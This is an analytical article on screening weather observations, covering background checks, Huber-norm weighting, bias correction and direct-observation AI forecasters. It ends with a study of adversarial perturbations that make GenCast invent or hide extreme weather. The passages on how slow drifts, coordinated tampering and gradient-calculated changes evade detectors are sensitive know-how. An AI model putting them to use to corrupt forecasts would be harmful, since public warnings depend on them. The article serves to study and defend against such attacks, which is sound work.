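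A graph network can pass information between weather stations much as GraphCast does between points on its global mesh. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, a 2026 comparison of interpolation methods, links each pair of stations within 50 km of each other and averages the information from each station's neighbours. It uses this network to extend forecast corrections to places without stations. A fault detector could use the same structure to predict each reading from its neighbours and flag readings far from the prediction, but this would not help with stations that have no neighbour within 50 km.

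ECMWF's design combines two LSTM autoencoders with a classifier. One autoencoder is trained on the past three months of data to detect sudden changes, and the other on the past year to detect drift. The classifier, a random forest, combines many decision trees to determine whether an alarm is false, how severe the event is and whether the data caused it. Its inputs include simultaneous alarms from other instruments and the current weather. When the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano erupted in January 2022, the shock wave disturbed readings from many satellites at once, and the system correctly attributed the alarms to something other than bad data.

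Dahoui reports fewer false alarms than with the old system but gives no rates, and notes that the classifier mostly reproduces the rules that staff used to label its training examples. In the 2023 version, the checks ran after data assimilation, so an alarm could protect later analyses but not the analysis that had already used the data.

The Met Éireann study does give rates. Spohn and colleagues used temperatures recorded every minute at one station, Athenry, in the west of Ireland. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on cleaned data from 2010 to 2022, except 2014, which they used for testing. They counted a reading as an anomaly if its reconstruction error exceeded the 99th percentile of errors on validation data.

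On the cleaned data for 2014, the LSTM flagged 266 readings when it processed one hour at a time, but only 36 when it processed three days at a time. All 36 were sudden changes in real weather, such as a drop in temperature when cloud or rain arrived. The network's only input was temperature, so it had no information about the rain.

The researchers then ran the three-day version on the raw data, which included the failure of one of the station's two thermometers in July. It flagged 678 readings, including 85 of the 107 (79%) that staff had flagged manually. Staff had replaced another 567 of the 678 with the second sensor's value or an estimate. The researchers counted six false positives, all near gaps in the data. A quality-control team would also have to dismiss the 20 flags on real weather, which brings the total to 26 false alarms, or about 4% of all flags.

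This is a good result for a single thermometer, but much of it probably comes from one badly broken sensor. The paper also reports 99.6% accuracy on valid readings, which isn't very informative because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. In one of the network's misses, late on 16 July, the faulty sensor read 22.15 °C while its twin read 12.88 °C. The network reconstructed 22.34 °C, close to the faulty value, and raised no alarm for that minute. It did flag the surrounding minutes, so a person reviewing the alarms would probably have found the error.

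### How many false alarms?

Suppose a centre checks ten million sound readings a day and their standardised departures follow a normal distribution. The chance that a normal variable lies more than 4 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, is about 0.0000633. The expected number of false alarms is

10,000,000 × 0.0000633 ≈ 630 a day.

Ten million is a conservative figure compared with ECMWF's 60 million a day, but the normal distribution is a less conservative assumption. Tavolato and Isaksen found that most kinds of departure follow the normal curve only out to one or two standard deviations. Departures beyond that are much more common than under a normal distribution, and an exponential tail fits them better. The table gives the daily false alarms for ten million sound readings under three assumptions, with the standard deviation taken from the bell-shaped centre of the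 distribution.

| Limit, in standard deviations | Normal distribution | Exponential tails beyond 2 | Exponential tails beyond 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27,000 | 72,000 | 560,000 |
| 4 | 630 | 9,800 | 210,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 1,300 | 76,000 |

Over about six weeks in late 2008, ECMWF's old background check rejected 0.58% of 5.4 million pressure readings from land stations, or about 31,000. Under a normal distribution, a limit of 5 standard deviations would reject about three. Some of the 31,000 were wrong, but the normal distribution is clearly a poor guide to how many readings a check will reject.

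The arithmetic also assumes that the readings are independent. Dependence does not change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. If the background misplaces a storm, dozens of good stations can fail the check in the same hour, and staff may mistake this for a network failure.

The rarer faults are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million readings are faulty and a limit of 4 catches 800 of them. The 630 false alarms would then make up 44% of all alarms. Lowering the limit to 3 might catch 950 faults, but it would raise 27,000 false alarms, about 97% of the total.

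The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Dropping one of many overlapping satellite readings loses little information, but sending a technician to a remote rain gauge is expensive. With this cost in mind, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) sets targets of at most 5% missed alarms and less than 20% false alarms for two rain-gauge networks, in Kenya and Oklahoma. To meet them, it allows up to 90 days to detect a fault. That delay is acceptable for a climate archive or a maintenance schedule, but too long for a flood forecast.

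### True extremes that fail the check

A wrongly rejected extreme reading may be the most valuable observation of the day, because it shows where the forecast is going wrong. Three storms crossed Europe in December 1999, killing more than 130 people and causing about 13 billion euros of losses (Ulbrich, Fink and colleagues, 2001, *Three extreme storms over Europe in December 1999*). During the second storm, Lothar, the pressure at Rouen in northern France fell by almost 26 hPa in three hours and rose by 28 hPa in the next three. ECMWF's automatic checks rejected the Rouen observations from 6 a.m. GMT on 26 December, along with several other extreme readings.

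The third storm, Martin, followed a day later. The checks in ERA-Interim, the reanalysis before ERA5, rejected most pressure readings near the storm's centre, so ERA-Interim placed the storm too far east. An analysis by hand showed that all the French readings were correct. Readings from neighbouring stations had agreed throughout, so comparing them could have prevented the rejections. Tavolato and Isaksen cite earlier work in which an adaptive neighbour check did so.

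Rejected observations were only part of the problem. At the height of Lothar, the lowest observed pressure was 962.4 hPa, but the lowest in ERA-Interim was 978.0 hPa. When Tavolato and Isaksen repeated the analysis with looser limits and a method that gives outliers less weight, the figure fell only to 976.9 hPa. A finer grid brought it to 974.3 hPa. The storm was too small for the model to represent well. If the barometer and background each had an error of 0.5 hPa, a departure as large as the original 15.6 hPa gap would have a standardised score of about 22, compared with 2.8 for the faulty thermometer in our example.

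Rejecting good data can also harm forecasts far away. In June 2008, ECMWF's five-day forecast for Europe was exceptionally poor, and Tavolato and Isaksen traced this to rejected balloon and aircraft readings high over North America. Most were only just outside the limits. Including them improved the forecast drastically.

Looser limits can let a repeated error distort the background. In a test run for December 1999, an Antarctic station reported pressures about 18 hPa off, probably because its recorded height was wrong. For a week the check rejected nearly all its readings. Then the departures shrank slightly and some readings passed under the relaxed limit. Each had little weight, but the station reported every hour with the same error. Within a few analyses the background had moved about 8 hPa towards the false value, which made the station look much more believable.

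Some weather services have tried varying the limit with the situation. COSMO, a consortium of European weather services, described a scheme in 2000 that widens the limit when a station also reports a rapid change in pressure, as Rouen did. After repeated wrong pressures from a single buoy badly distorted a regional analysis, Schraff (2013), at the German weather service, added a check against a second forecast, the one that supplies conditions at the edges of the regional model. Schraff then tested the check on Lothar to see whether it would reject good data. It initially rejected four observations, but a follow-up check restored them.

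Training data need checking too. *Vernier* (2026), which describes an AI model for local weather, compares station readings with analyses from HRRR, an American high-resolution weather model, before using them for training. The filter judges each reading's difference from the analysis against the usual size of such differences, so a record temperature can pass if the analysis is also very warm. It removes little except wind data. But if it removes a genuine local extreme, the model cannot learn from it, and the test scores will not reflect the loss because the developers filter the test data in the same way.

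### Why results on natural faults say little about deliberate ones

A detection rate is an average over the faults in a particular test. A detector that finds 79% of natural faults may find none of the changes made by someone who knows its limit. With a limit of 3 and the error sizes in our example, a false reading can be up to 4.2 °C above the background and still pass.

Tests on natural faults also tend to spread them at random. In the rain-gauge experiments, 5% or 10% of the gauges, randomly placed, were faulty, so most of their neighbours still worked. A coordinated change can instead alter neighbouring sensors together. In the example with two thermometers, warming both by 4 °C produces no reconstruction error, because the detector has learned that they warm together in real weather.

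A classifier may misinterpret a coordinated change. ECMWF's system attributed the Hunga Tonga alarms to something other than bad data mainly because many independent sources were affected at once. Tampering that reached many data sources could look similar. Dahoui suggests training future versions on simulated hacking and tampering. That would help against the kinds of tampering that were simulated, but an attacker who can test changes against the detector may find others that it misses.

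## Correcting suspect observations, with and without data assimilation

After a check flags the 22 °C reading, a forecasting centre can discard it, give it less weight or subtract an estimated error from it. Each choice leads to a different analysis and depends on an assumption about why the reading differs from the background.

### Rejection and gross-error weighting

Rejecting the reading leaves the analysis at the background value of 18 °C. That is the best result if the thermometer is broken, but if warm air has really arrived, the analysis keeps the forecast's full error. A fixed limit also makes the analysis jump when a reading crosses it. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, a reading of 22.2 °C passes and gives an analysis of 20.1 °C, but a reading of 22.3 °C fails and gives 18 °C.

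ECMWF therefore rejects observations outright only in extreme cases. According to Holm (2014), *Variational Quality Control*, the centre first drops instruments on a blacklist, then compares the remaining observations with the background, and adjusts the weights of those that pass during assimilation. In the version in operation since May 2026, described in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY50R1*, the software flags land-station reports more than 3 standard deviations from the background but rejects them only beyond 18. With the error sizes in our example, it would reject readings above 43.5 °C, so the analysis would use the 22 °C reading.

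Variational quality control sets the weight of such a reading during the assimilation itself. It treats every observation as a draw from one of two distributions. A sound reading follows a normal distribution N around the true value, with standard deviation σ_o. A reading with a gross error, one too large to belong to the instrument's normal errors, could fall anywhere in a wide range with the same density F. If A is the probability of a gross error before anyone looks at the reading, the combined density is

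p(y) = (1 − A)N + AF

and the weight is the probability that the reading is sound, given the current estimate of the temperature:

w = (1 − A)N / [(1 − A)N + AF]

ECMWF estimates A from past data. For our thermometer, let A be 5%, which is high but makes the effect visible, and let faulty readings fall anywhere between 16 and 26 °C. F is then 0.1 per degree, the example value in JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters*. When both error sizes are 1 °C, the weighted analysis is

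x = (x_b + wy)/(1 + w)

The weight depends on x and x depends on the weight, so the software has to update them in turn. If the calculation starts from the background, the reading is 4 °C away and gets a weight of 2.5%, which moves the estimate to 18.1 °C. The reading is now slightly closer, so its weight rises a little, and the calculation settles at 18.2 °C with a weight of 5%. But if the calculation starts from the plain analysis of 20 °C, the reading is only 2 °C away and gets a weight of 91%, and the calculation settles at 19.9 °C.

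Both answers are local minima of the same cost function. When we include the background's own error, the odds that this reading is faulty are almost exactly even, and the method settles on one answer or the other depending on where it starts. ECMWF used to run the first pass of 4D-Var without this weighting and apply it only in later passes. Since version 49R1 of its system, it has applied the weighting from the first pass. In our one-station example, that change alone would move the analysis from 19.9 to 18.2 °C.

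In a full analysis, neighbouring stations usually determine how much weight our reading gets. If they also report about 22 °C, they raise the estimate, and our reading regains its weight in the next pass. If they report 18 °C, its weight stays close to zero. The software labels an observation as rejected when its final probability of gross error exceeds 75%, but the observation keeps its small remaining weight.

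### The Huber norm

A flat distribution implies that a reading far from the background carries no information. The exponential tails that Tavolato and Isaksen found do not fit this assumption, and most outliers seemed to contain some useful signal. In September 2009 ECMWF changed to the Huber norm for most observations other than satellite data. Let δ = (y − x)/σ_o. The observation's term in the cost function becomes

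ρ(δ) = δ² if |δ| ≤ c, and ρ(δ) = 2c|δ| − c² if |δ| > c

Up to the transition point c, this is the ordinary squared penalty. Beyond c the penalty grows in a straight line, so its slope, which is the reading's pull on the analysis, stops increasing. Setting the derivative of the whole cost function to zero gives, for a large positive departure,

x_a = x_b + cσ_b²/σ_o

With c = 1 and our error sizes, the analysis is 18 + 1 = 19 °C. The reading no longer appears in the formula, so a reading of 26 °C gives the same result as one of 22 °C.

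| Reading (°C) | Plain weighting | Rejection above 3 standard deviations | Gross-error weighting | Huber norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 22 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.2 or 19.9 | 19.0 |
| 26 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

The Huber norm is somewhat less accurate than gross-error weighting in the clear cases. If the 26 °C reading is a fault, gross-error weighting produces a perfect analysis, while the Huber norm produces one that is 1 °C too warm. However, the Huber norm gives every reading some weight, and its cost function has a single minimum.

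This let ECMWF relax its background check. In the trial of late 2008, the share of land-station pressure reports that the check rejected fell from 0.58% to 0.19%, while the share that entered the analysis with less than a quarter of full weight rose from 0.11% to 0.42%. For the storm Martin, every pressure report near the centre now had a weight of at least 16%. The analysed storm moved west, towards its true position, and Holm reports that its lowest pressure fell from 970 to 968 hPa; the lowest observation was 963.5 hPa. Over three ordinary months, the method brought a small gain in the northern hemisphere and none in the southern, so the case for it depends mostly on extreme weather.

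ECMWF also reduced the assumed error of ordinary readings, because σ_o no longer had to cover the outliers. It multiplies the old value by a factor of 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1. For c = 1 the factor is 0.75, which raises the analysis in our example to 19.3 °C. As of 2014, ECMWF still used gross-error weighting for satellite data, partly because cloud and rain produce large humps in the distribution of departures that a Huber curve does not fit.

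### When many observations are wrong together

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can move its result arbitrarily far. It is practically zero for a mean, since a single bad value is enough, and 50% for a median. The five neighbouring stations from the previous section read 17.4, 17.8, 18.0, 18.3 and 18.5 °C. If someone adds 4 °C to the two warmest, the mean rises to 19.6 °C but the median stays at 18.0 °C. If the middle station also gains 4 °C, the median jumps to 22.0 °C, and the two unaltered stations become the outliers.

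A more careful neighbour check has the same limit. ESA's *Intro to quality control and bias correction of observations* describes one that leaves out each observation in turn, makes a local analysis from the rest and compares the two. The check repeats this until it rejects no more observations. When three of the five stations are 4 °C too warm, the analysis used to test a sound station is also far too warm.

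The Huber norm also has a breakdown point of 50% when many stations measure one shared temperature, because it caps every reading's pull at the same level. The share that matters is the corrupted fraction of local observations, not of ECMWF's 60 million daily observations, and a remote island may have only one thermometer. There the background gradually follows the sensor, as in the earlier example of a sudden fault. If the thermometer stays at 22 °C, successive analyses with the Huber norm are 19, 20, 21 and 21.5 °C, one analysis behind the 20, 21, 21.5 and 21.75 °C produced by plain weighting.

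Frequent reports remove even that delay. Suppose that the thermometer reports 22 °C every hour and the assimilation takes in twelve reports at once, treating their errors as independent. Plain weighting gives

x_a = 18 + 4 × 12/13 ≈ 21.7 °C

The Huber norm also gives 21.7 °C, because the twelve reports pull the analysis so close to 22 °C that no departure exceeds the cap. Gross-error weighting gives the same result, even from the starting point where a single reading had almost no influence.

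The formula goes wrong because it assumes the errors are independent. If each report had a separate 5% chance of a gross error, the chance of twelve at once would be 0.05¹², or about 2 in 10 million billion, so the formula treats agreement among twelve reports as near-proof that they are right. But one broken thermometer produces all twelve, so the real chance is still about 5%. The same is true of twelve neighbouring stations whose reports pass through one compromised relay computer. The same false agreement let the Antarctic station in the previous section pull ECMWF's background towards its error.

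ECMWF had already met this problem in 1998, when it began to use hourly pressure reports and isolated stations with a constant error distorted the analysis. Järvinen, Andersson and Bouttier (1999), in *Variational assimilation of time sequences of surface observations with serially correlated errors*, treated part of the error as common to all reports from one station, and kept or rejected each station's sequence as a whole. If the reports share all of their error, twelve identical reports count as one, and our analysis returns to 20 °C with plain weighting or 19 °C with the Huber norm.

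A centre could assume shared errors between neighbouring stations in the same way, but it would then also discount neighbours that agree about a real storm. Holm lists as an advantage of the Huber norm that a group of observations with large, consistent departures can influence the analysis. That property moved the storm Martin to the right place, but it would also let a coordinated false signal through. To tell a real storm from a false signal, the centre needs information beyond the readings, such as which stations share an owner, a maintenance crew or a data line.

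### Bias correction and its anchors

Many instruments have a steady error, and a centre can keep using them if it subtracts the error first. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY49R1* explains that the centre corrects some data, including balloon measurements, beforehand, but estimates most corrections during 4D-Var. This is variational bias correction. It gives each group of observations, such as one satellite channel or one type of aircraft, a correction

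b = β₀ + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + …

where the p's are quantities that might explain the error, such as the satellite's viewing position or the height of the sun. The assimilation adjusts the β's together with the weather. With one station and one constant correction β, the cost function is

J(x, β) = (x − x_b)²/σ_b² + (β − β_b)²/σ_β² + (y − β − x)²/σ_o²

Here β_b is the correction from the previous analysis, and σ_β sets how freely it can change. ECMWF sets σ_β² = σ_o²/M, where M is a stiffness: the old correction counts as much as M new observations. If D is the departure after the old correction and S = σ_b² + σ_β² + σ_o², the solution is

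x_a = x_b + (σ_b²/S)D and β_a = β_b + (σ_β²/S)D

With M = 10 and the usual error sizes, σ_β² is 0.1 and S is 2.1. The first time our station reads 4 °C too warm, the temperature rises by 1.9 °C and the correction by only 0.2 °C. What happens after that depends on the rest of the network.

If good neighbours bring the background back to 18 °C each time, the correction closes 1/21 of the remaining gap at every analysis. It covers half of the error after about 14 analyses, or three and a half days, and eventually nearly all of it. Without neighbours, the background also moves towards the faulty reading, and the departure reaches zero once the background's shift and the correction add up to 4 °C. The ratio of the shift to the correction is σ_b² to σ_β², here ten to one, so the analysis ends 3.6 °C too warm and the correction stops at 0.4 °C.

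The same calculation applies to a slow, deliberate drift. If an attacker adds 0.001 °C between analyses, as in the earlier drift example, the reading is about 1.5 °C too warm after a year. With good neighbours, the correction closely tracks the drift, and the error in the analysis levels off at dσ_b²/σ_β², or 0.01 °C, where d is the drift per analysis. Without neighbours, ten elevenths of the drift, or about 1.3 °C, ends up in the analysis. Bias correction can therefore remove almost all of a slow drift, but only while other data keep the background from drifting too.

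Anchors are observations that the assimilation uses without bias correction, so that it has a reference for correcting other instruments. A common anchor is radio occultation, in which a receiver in orbit measures how the atmosphere bends the signals of navigation satellites. Radio occultation is most useful several kilometres up and helps less with the temperature at a surface station. If an attacker shifted the readings of all the stations in a region together, the surface analysis there would have few anchors.

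Bias correction can also fail if its limits do not match those of the background check, as the Antarctic station showed. ECMWF's pressure correction worked only for departures up to 15 hPa, so in that test it did not correct an error of 18 hPa until the background had moved about 8 hPa towards the false value. It then removed 9 hPa and left the analysis 9 hPa too low for the rest of the test. When Tavolato and Isaksen extended the limit to 25 hPa, the scheme removed 17 hPa and the problem disappeared. They had noticed the problem only because they had a second analysis for comparison.

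A correction also persists after the fault ends. If someone heats a thermometer by 4 °C for a month and then stops, the software keeps subtracting 4 °C from readings that are now correct, and the first new analysis is about 1.9 °C too cold. A steady departure may also come from the forecast model. ECMWF's 4D-Var estimates the model's errors at the same time, and the May 2026 version does so in the lowest part of the atmosphere, with an allowance for errors that follow the daily cycle. Any lasting departure near the ground could therefore come from the weather, the instrument or the model, and the assumed error sizes largely determine how the assimilation divides it among them.

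### Filling gaps and repairing long records

Rejecting an observation doesn't leave a gap in an analysis, because the background and neighbouring observations supply the value. But a model that needs a fixed list of inputs, as many electricity and river models do, needs a replacement for each rejected value. The simplest replacement is the last good value, but this works poorly when a river gauge fails during a flood, because the model receives a steady level while the water rises. An estimate from neighbouring stations is usually better. For example, if a station is normally 0.5 °C warmer than the mean of the five stations around it, and that mean is now 18.0 °C, the estimate is 18.5 °C.

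A value estimated from neighbouring observations adds no new information, and a model that treats it as a measurement counts those neighbours twice. Developers can add an input that marks filled values and hide some readings at random during training so that the model learns to handle gaps. Learned models can also fill much larger gaps. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that researchers used AIFS-DOP, a version of AIFS trained directly on observations, to reconstruct the full state of the atmosphere from 1981 to 2022.

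Homogenisation repairs long records. It removes shifts that come from the way of measuring, such as a new thermometer screen or a move to another site. Analysts first subtract the average of neighbouring stations from the record, which takes out most of the weather. They then look for a year at which the differences jump. In the widely used standard normal homogeneity test, they scale the n yearly differences to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and calculate for each possible break after year k

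T(k) = kz̄₁² + (n − k)z̄₂²

where z̄₁ and z̄₂ are the averages before and after the break. Suppose a station has 20 years of differences that scatter by 0.2 °C, and a new screen lowers the readings by 0.5 °C after year 10. T(10) is then about 12, well above the value of roughly 7 that chance alone would exceed in one record out of twenty. The analysts subtract 0.5 °C from the first ten years. They normally adjust the old data to the present instrument, which also suits forecasting, because a model that trains on the adjusted record will receive live readings on the same scale.

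The test fails if all the neighbours change together, for example when a national service replaces every screen in one year. It also needs years of later data, so it can clean a training archive but cannot help with today's forecast.

### Models that start from the observations

Direct-observation models skip most of these steps. ECMWF's GraphDOP encodes 12 hours of observations as 1,024 numbers at each of about 40,000 points around the globe (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025, *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*). A second network steps these numbers forward in time, and a third turns them into predictions of what thermometers, balloons and satellite channels will measure. Training compares these predictions with the measurements that later arrived and doesn't use a reanalysis.

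The real-time prototype, AI-DOP, belongs to the same line of research but uses a version of AIFS. ECMWF described it in November 2026. It puts observations on a grid and steps through the latest 30 hours in five windows before forecasting. It uses only some of the available instruments and can deliver a forecast within minutes of the last observation.

Aardvark Weather, an earlier system from outside ECMWF, also produces a ten-day forecast from observations, on a coarse 1.5-degree grid. HealDA replaces only the assimilation step. It turns 24 hours of data, around ten million values, into an analysis in under a second on one graphics processor, and an existing AI weather model then makes the forecast from that analysis. Unlike 4D-Var, HealDA receives no background.

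These models still receive some screened data. AI-DOP shares ECMWF's acquisition and pre-processing software with 4D-Var, so the same programs decode and sort its reports. But the background check and variational quality control come later, inside the assimilation system. In a conference talk, ECMWF (2025) stated as a principle of the approach that no weather-model fields or physical equations enter pre-processing or quality control, which rules out a comparison with the usual background. In an April 2026 presentation, ECMWF notes that the training data include instruments the physical system does not use, and adds that "quality control is still important". The November description lists real-time quality control among the open challenges, along with planned and unplanned changes in the observing network. Screening matters to the model's skill as well as its safety. For radio occultation,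 a kind of satellite data, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-DOP*, report that better quality control and scaling allowed the model to pick up a useful signal.

On ordinary days, GraphDOP already forecasts well near the ground. Boucher and colleagues compared its forecasts for June 2022 with those of ECMWF's physical model, at the same resolution and against real measurements. GraphDOP's two-metre temperatures had a typical error of 1.8 °C at the start of the forecast, against 2.4 °C for the physical model, and remained more accurate until day 4. Its winds near the ground were more accurate through day 10. Higher up, outside the tropics, the two were equally accurate for 24 to 36 hours, after which the physical model was better. The test near the ground favours GraphDOP somewhat, because it learns to predict station readings while a physical model predicts averages over grid boxes.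 June is also an easier month to forecast, and the errors were higher in winter.

Gupta and colleagues, who built HealDA, judge that Aardvark matches ECMWF's physical model only at the longest lead times, when Aardvark's forecasts have become visibly smooth. HealDA's analyses are weakest in the upper air. Near the ground, their temperature and wind errors, measured against ERA5, are about the same as those of ECMWF's operational analyses.

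There is less evidence on faulty and missing data. *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning* (Fan, Fei and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing that learned assimilation resists observation errors well but can get much worse when its inputs differ from those in training. Gaining or losing a satellite would change the inputs in this way, as would a new kind of fault. Withholding data harms learned forecasts even when a physical system makes the analysis. *OSEs with IFS and AIFS* reports ECMWF experiments in which removing a type of observation tended to harm AIFS more than the physical model, although AIFS remained better overall.

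An experiment in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a test with false data, though they designed it for another purpose. Their method adjusts an existing analysis until a short forecast from an AI weather model fits the observations. They gave it artificial temperatures at scattered points several kilometres above the Tibetan Plateau, shifted by between −5 and +5 °C. The analysis shifted almost in proportion, including between the points, where there were no observations. Forecasts from the warm and cold versions differed for ten days. Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that the method uses its observations. The results also show no sign that it caps an observation's influence as the Huber norm does, at least for shifts of up to 5 °C when all the points agree.

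### What a model can learn from raw data

The case for skipping assimilation is that assimilation discards good information along with bad. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations*, the 2024 proposal behind AI-DOP, argued that working directly from observations avoids many of the difficulties of traditional assimilation and makes more kinds of data usable. But skipping assimilation also removes a filter for bad observations, and whether a trained network can replace that filter depends on what its training data contained.

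A network can learn which instruments are poor. If one type of thermometer has an error of 3 °C and another an error of 1 °C, the poorer type is less useful for predicting later measurements, so training reduces its influence. In the one-variable example, the best weights are 0.1 for the poorer type and 0.5 for the better one, which match the gain formula. The network must be able to tell the instruments apart. HealDA receives the sensor type, satellite and channel with each value, so it can treat a noisy channel differently from a good one.

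It can even learn something like gross-error weighting, without anyone having to choose between two low points or set a transition point. A network that minimises squared error learns to give the average outcome for each pattern of inputs. Suppose that 5% of the training readings were faulty, as in the earlier example, and that the other inputs point to 18 °C. When the thermometer read 22 °C, it was faulty about half the time, so the average outcome is 19 °C, midway between 18 and 20 °C. When it read 26 °C, it was nearly always faulty, so the average outcome is about 18 °C.

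But suppose that developers removed every faulty reading before training. Every large departure in the training data would then be real, and the best answers would be 20 and 22 °C, the same as with plain weighting. Combining clean training data with lightly screened live data is therefore the worst arrangement. It arises easily because developers have years to check an archive but only minutes to check a live report. They can avoid it by leaving realistic faults in the training inputs, or adding artificial ones, while keeping the target values clean.

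Targets need that care because GraphDOP also learns to predict station readings. If a station has read 2 °C too warm for ten years, the most accurate prediction of its next reading is also 2 °C too warm, and a model that reproduces the error will score better when tested against that station. This is more than a remote possibility, because Tavolato and Isaksen found that faulty automatic instruments tend to be wrong all the time.

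Training on raw data is thus a reasonable defence against the everyday faults that are common in the archives. It offers little protection against a sensor that was reliable throughout training and then fails in a new way, and even less against coordinated tampering, of which the archives contain almost no examples. A fair test would be to feed the same corrupted observations to AI-DOP and 4D-Var and compare the forecasts. The scores above come from ordinary months, so they cannot replace this test.

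Direct-observation models could also have their own background check, which would compare each new report with the model's previous forecast before the report enters the model. GraphDOP can supply the expected value because it can predict any type of observation it has trained on, at any place and time. An ECMWF presentation lists real-time quality control of observations among the possible uses of AI-DOP. The check would still be weakened by a faulty thermometer's earlier readings, which would already have influenced the forecast used to test its new ones.

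## Adversarial observations: small changes calculated to move a forecast

An adversarial observation is one that someone has altered slightly, after calculating how the alteration will change a forecast. The attacker starts from the forecast they want and works backwards to the changes that would produce it, which are usually spread over many values. Someone who heats a thermometer also creates a false reading, but leaves its effect on the forecast to chance.

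### Why calculated changes do more than random noise

Suppose that tomorrow's forecast temperature at our station depends on 10,000 input values. Raising any one of them by 1 °C changes the forecast by 0.01 °C, upwards for half of the inputs and downwards for the other half. If every input has a random error of typically 0.1 °C, most of the effects cancel out, and the forecast changes by about

0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1 °C.

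An attacker who knows the direction of each effect can raise one half of the inputs by 0.1 °C and lower the other half by the same amount. All the effects now add up:

0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10 °C.

A calculated change and random noise can alter each input by the same typical amount, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at a single value. With n inputs, though, the calculated change moves the forecast √n times as far as the noise does. GenCast reads about ten million values, which would make the factor about 3,200. This is a rough guide, since real models respond linearly only to very small changes, but it explains why a model that withstands random noise may still be easy to attack.

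### The attacker's problem

Let f be the forecast model, x_a the analysis it starts from and δ the change to that analysis. Let A be a number that measures how far a forecast is from the one the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that

minimises A(f(x_a + δ)), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that we assume the attacker can make unnoticed. How we measure the size of the change also matters, because a limit on the average change lets a few values change a lot. The attacker can choose A to suit almost any aim. To invent a storm over London, the attacker could set A to minus the forecast wind speed there. To hide a real storm, the attacker could set A to the forecast rainfall.

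A gradient lists how much A would change for a small change in each input. It takes only as much computation as a few forecasts, whereas changing one value at a time would take ten million forecasts just to find the best direction for a first small step. Developers already compute gradients to train neural networks, working backwards through the model from the error in its output to find how to adjust its parameters. An attacker uses the gradient to adjust the inputs instead, in many small steps that stay within the budget.

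Forecasting centres solve a similar problem every day when they run 4D-Var, which uses gradients of a physical model to search for an initial state that fits the observations. The attacker searches for one that fits an invented outcome instead.

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. The parameters of GenCast, GraphCast, FourCastNet and AIFS are all public.

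### Invented and hidden extremes in GenCast

GenCast is difficult to attack because computing a gradient through its dozens of refinement steps takes too much computation, and its random starting noise means the same input change can have different effects in different runs. Imgrund and colleagues approximated the process with a few of its steps. For comparison, they tried two existing methods designed for image generators and robot controllers, but neither produced extreme wind or rain within the same budget.

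The researchers picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They then altered the ERA5 analyses from two days earlier to raise the forecast wind, temperature or rain at that place. They defined an extreme as a departure from normal that the average place exceeds in about one year in a hundred.

| Forecast quantity | Average rise in noise needed for an extreme | Average shift at the largest budget, a 0.25% rise |
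|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 mm |

The largest shifts are better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a useful attack. Adding 24.6 °C to a 30 °C day gives a forecast close to the highest temperature ever measured on Earth, which no forecaster would believe. The smaller budgets are more worrying because they were enough to produce an extreme but possible forecast. Places far from the equator needed somewhat larger changes, though still within the budget.

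Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events, with changes made two and a half days before each peak. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020, the altered forecast had no rain in the target area. The storm appeared to rain itself out over the sea, which looked plausible. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the forecast landfall moved away from New Orleans to a place they had chosen. The 2006 European heat wave also vanished, but the forecast overshot to between 5 and 10 °C around the North Sea, which would look absurd during a summer heat wave. Because they tested only three events, which they picked themselves, the results don't show how often such changes would succeed.

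### What the 0.1% refers to

Imgrund and colleagues' experiments changed the analysis rather than the measurements, in every variable and at all 65,160 grid points. In the abstract, however, they write that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. The percentages in the table give the amount of noise added relative to the background error, not the share of values changed.

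Even so, the figure has two possible meanings. The paper describes the limit as 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. With our background error of 1 °C, that would be a typical change of 0.0025 °C. But the horizontal axis of the results is labelled as an increase in noise, and the paper's formula for total noise adds variances. If the total rises by 0.25%, the change itself has a standard deviation of

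ε = σ_b √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07σ_b

or 0.07 °C in our example. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack and give the original limit as 0.07 in "normalized units". This fits the second meaning if the unit is the background error, so the largest change was probably about 7% of that error. A 0.1% rise in noise would then correspond to a change of about 4.5%.

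Changes of 0.0025 °C and 0.07 °C are both small for a thermometer, but the larger one would be harder for an attacker to make undetected. Suppose one satellite has a weight of 1% in the analysis at some point. To move the analysis by 0.0025 °C, the attacker would have to shift the satellite's value by 0.25 °C, which is well within normal errors. Moving it by 0.07 °C would take a shift of 7 °C, which would fail a background check with a limit of 3 standard deviations.

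The comparison with a single satellite is also an estimate. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's system, so Imgrund and colleagues assigned each of them 1% of the total observation error and set the budget below that. They call this conservative, which may be true of the amount of noise. But the attacker can still choose almost any pattern of changes in every variable across the globe, which no single satellite would allow.

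### Does the attack exploit the atmosphere or the model?

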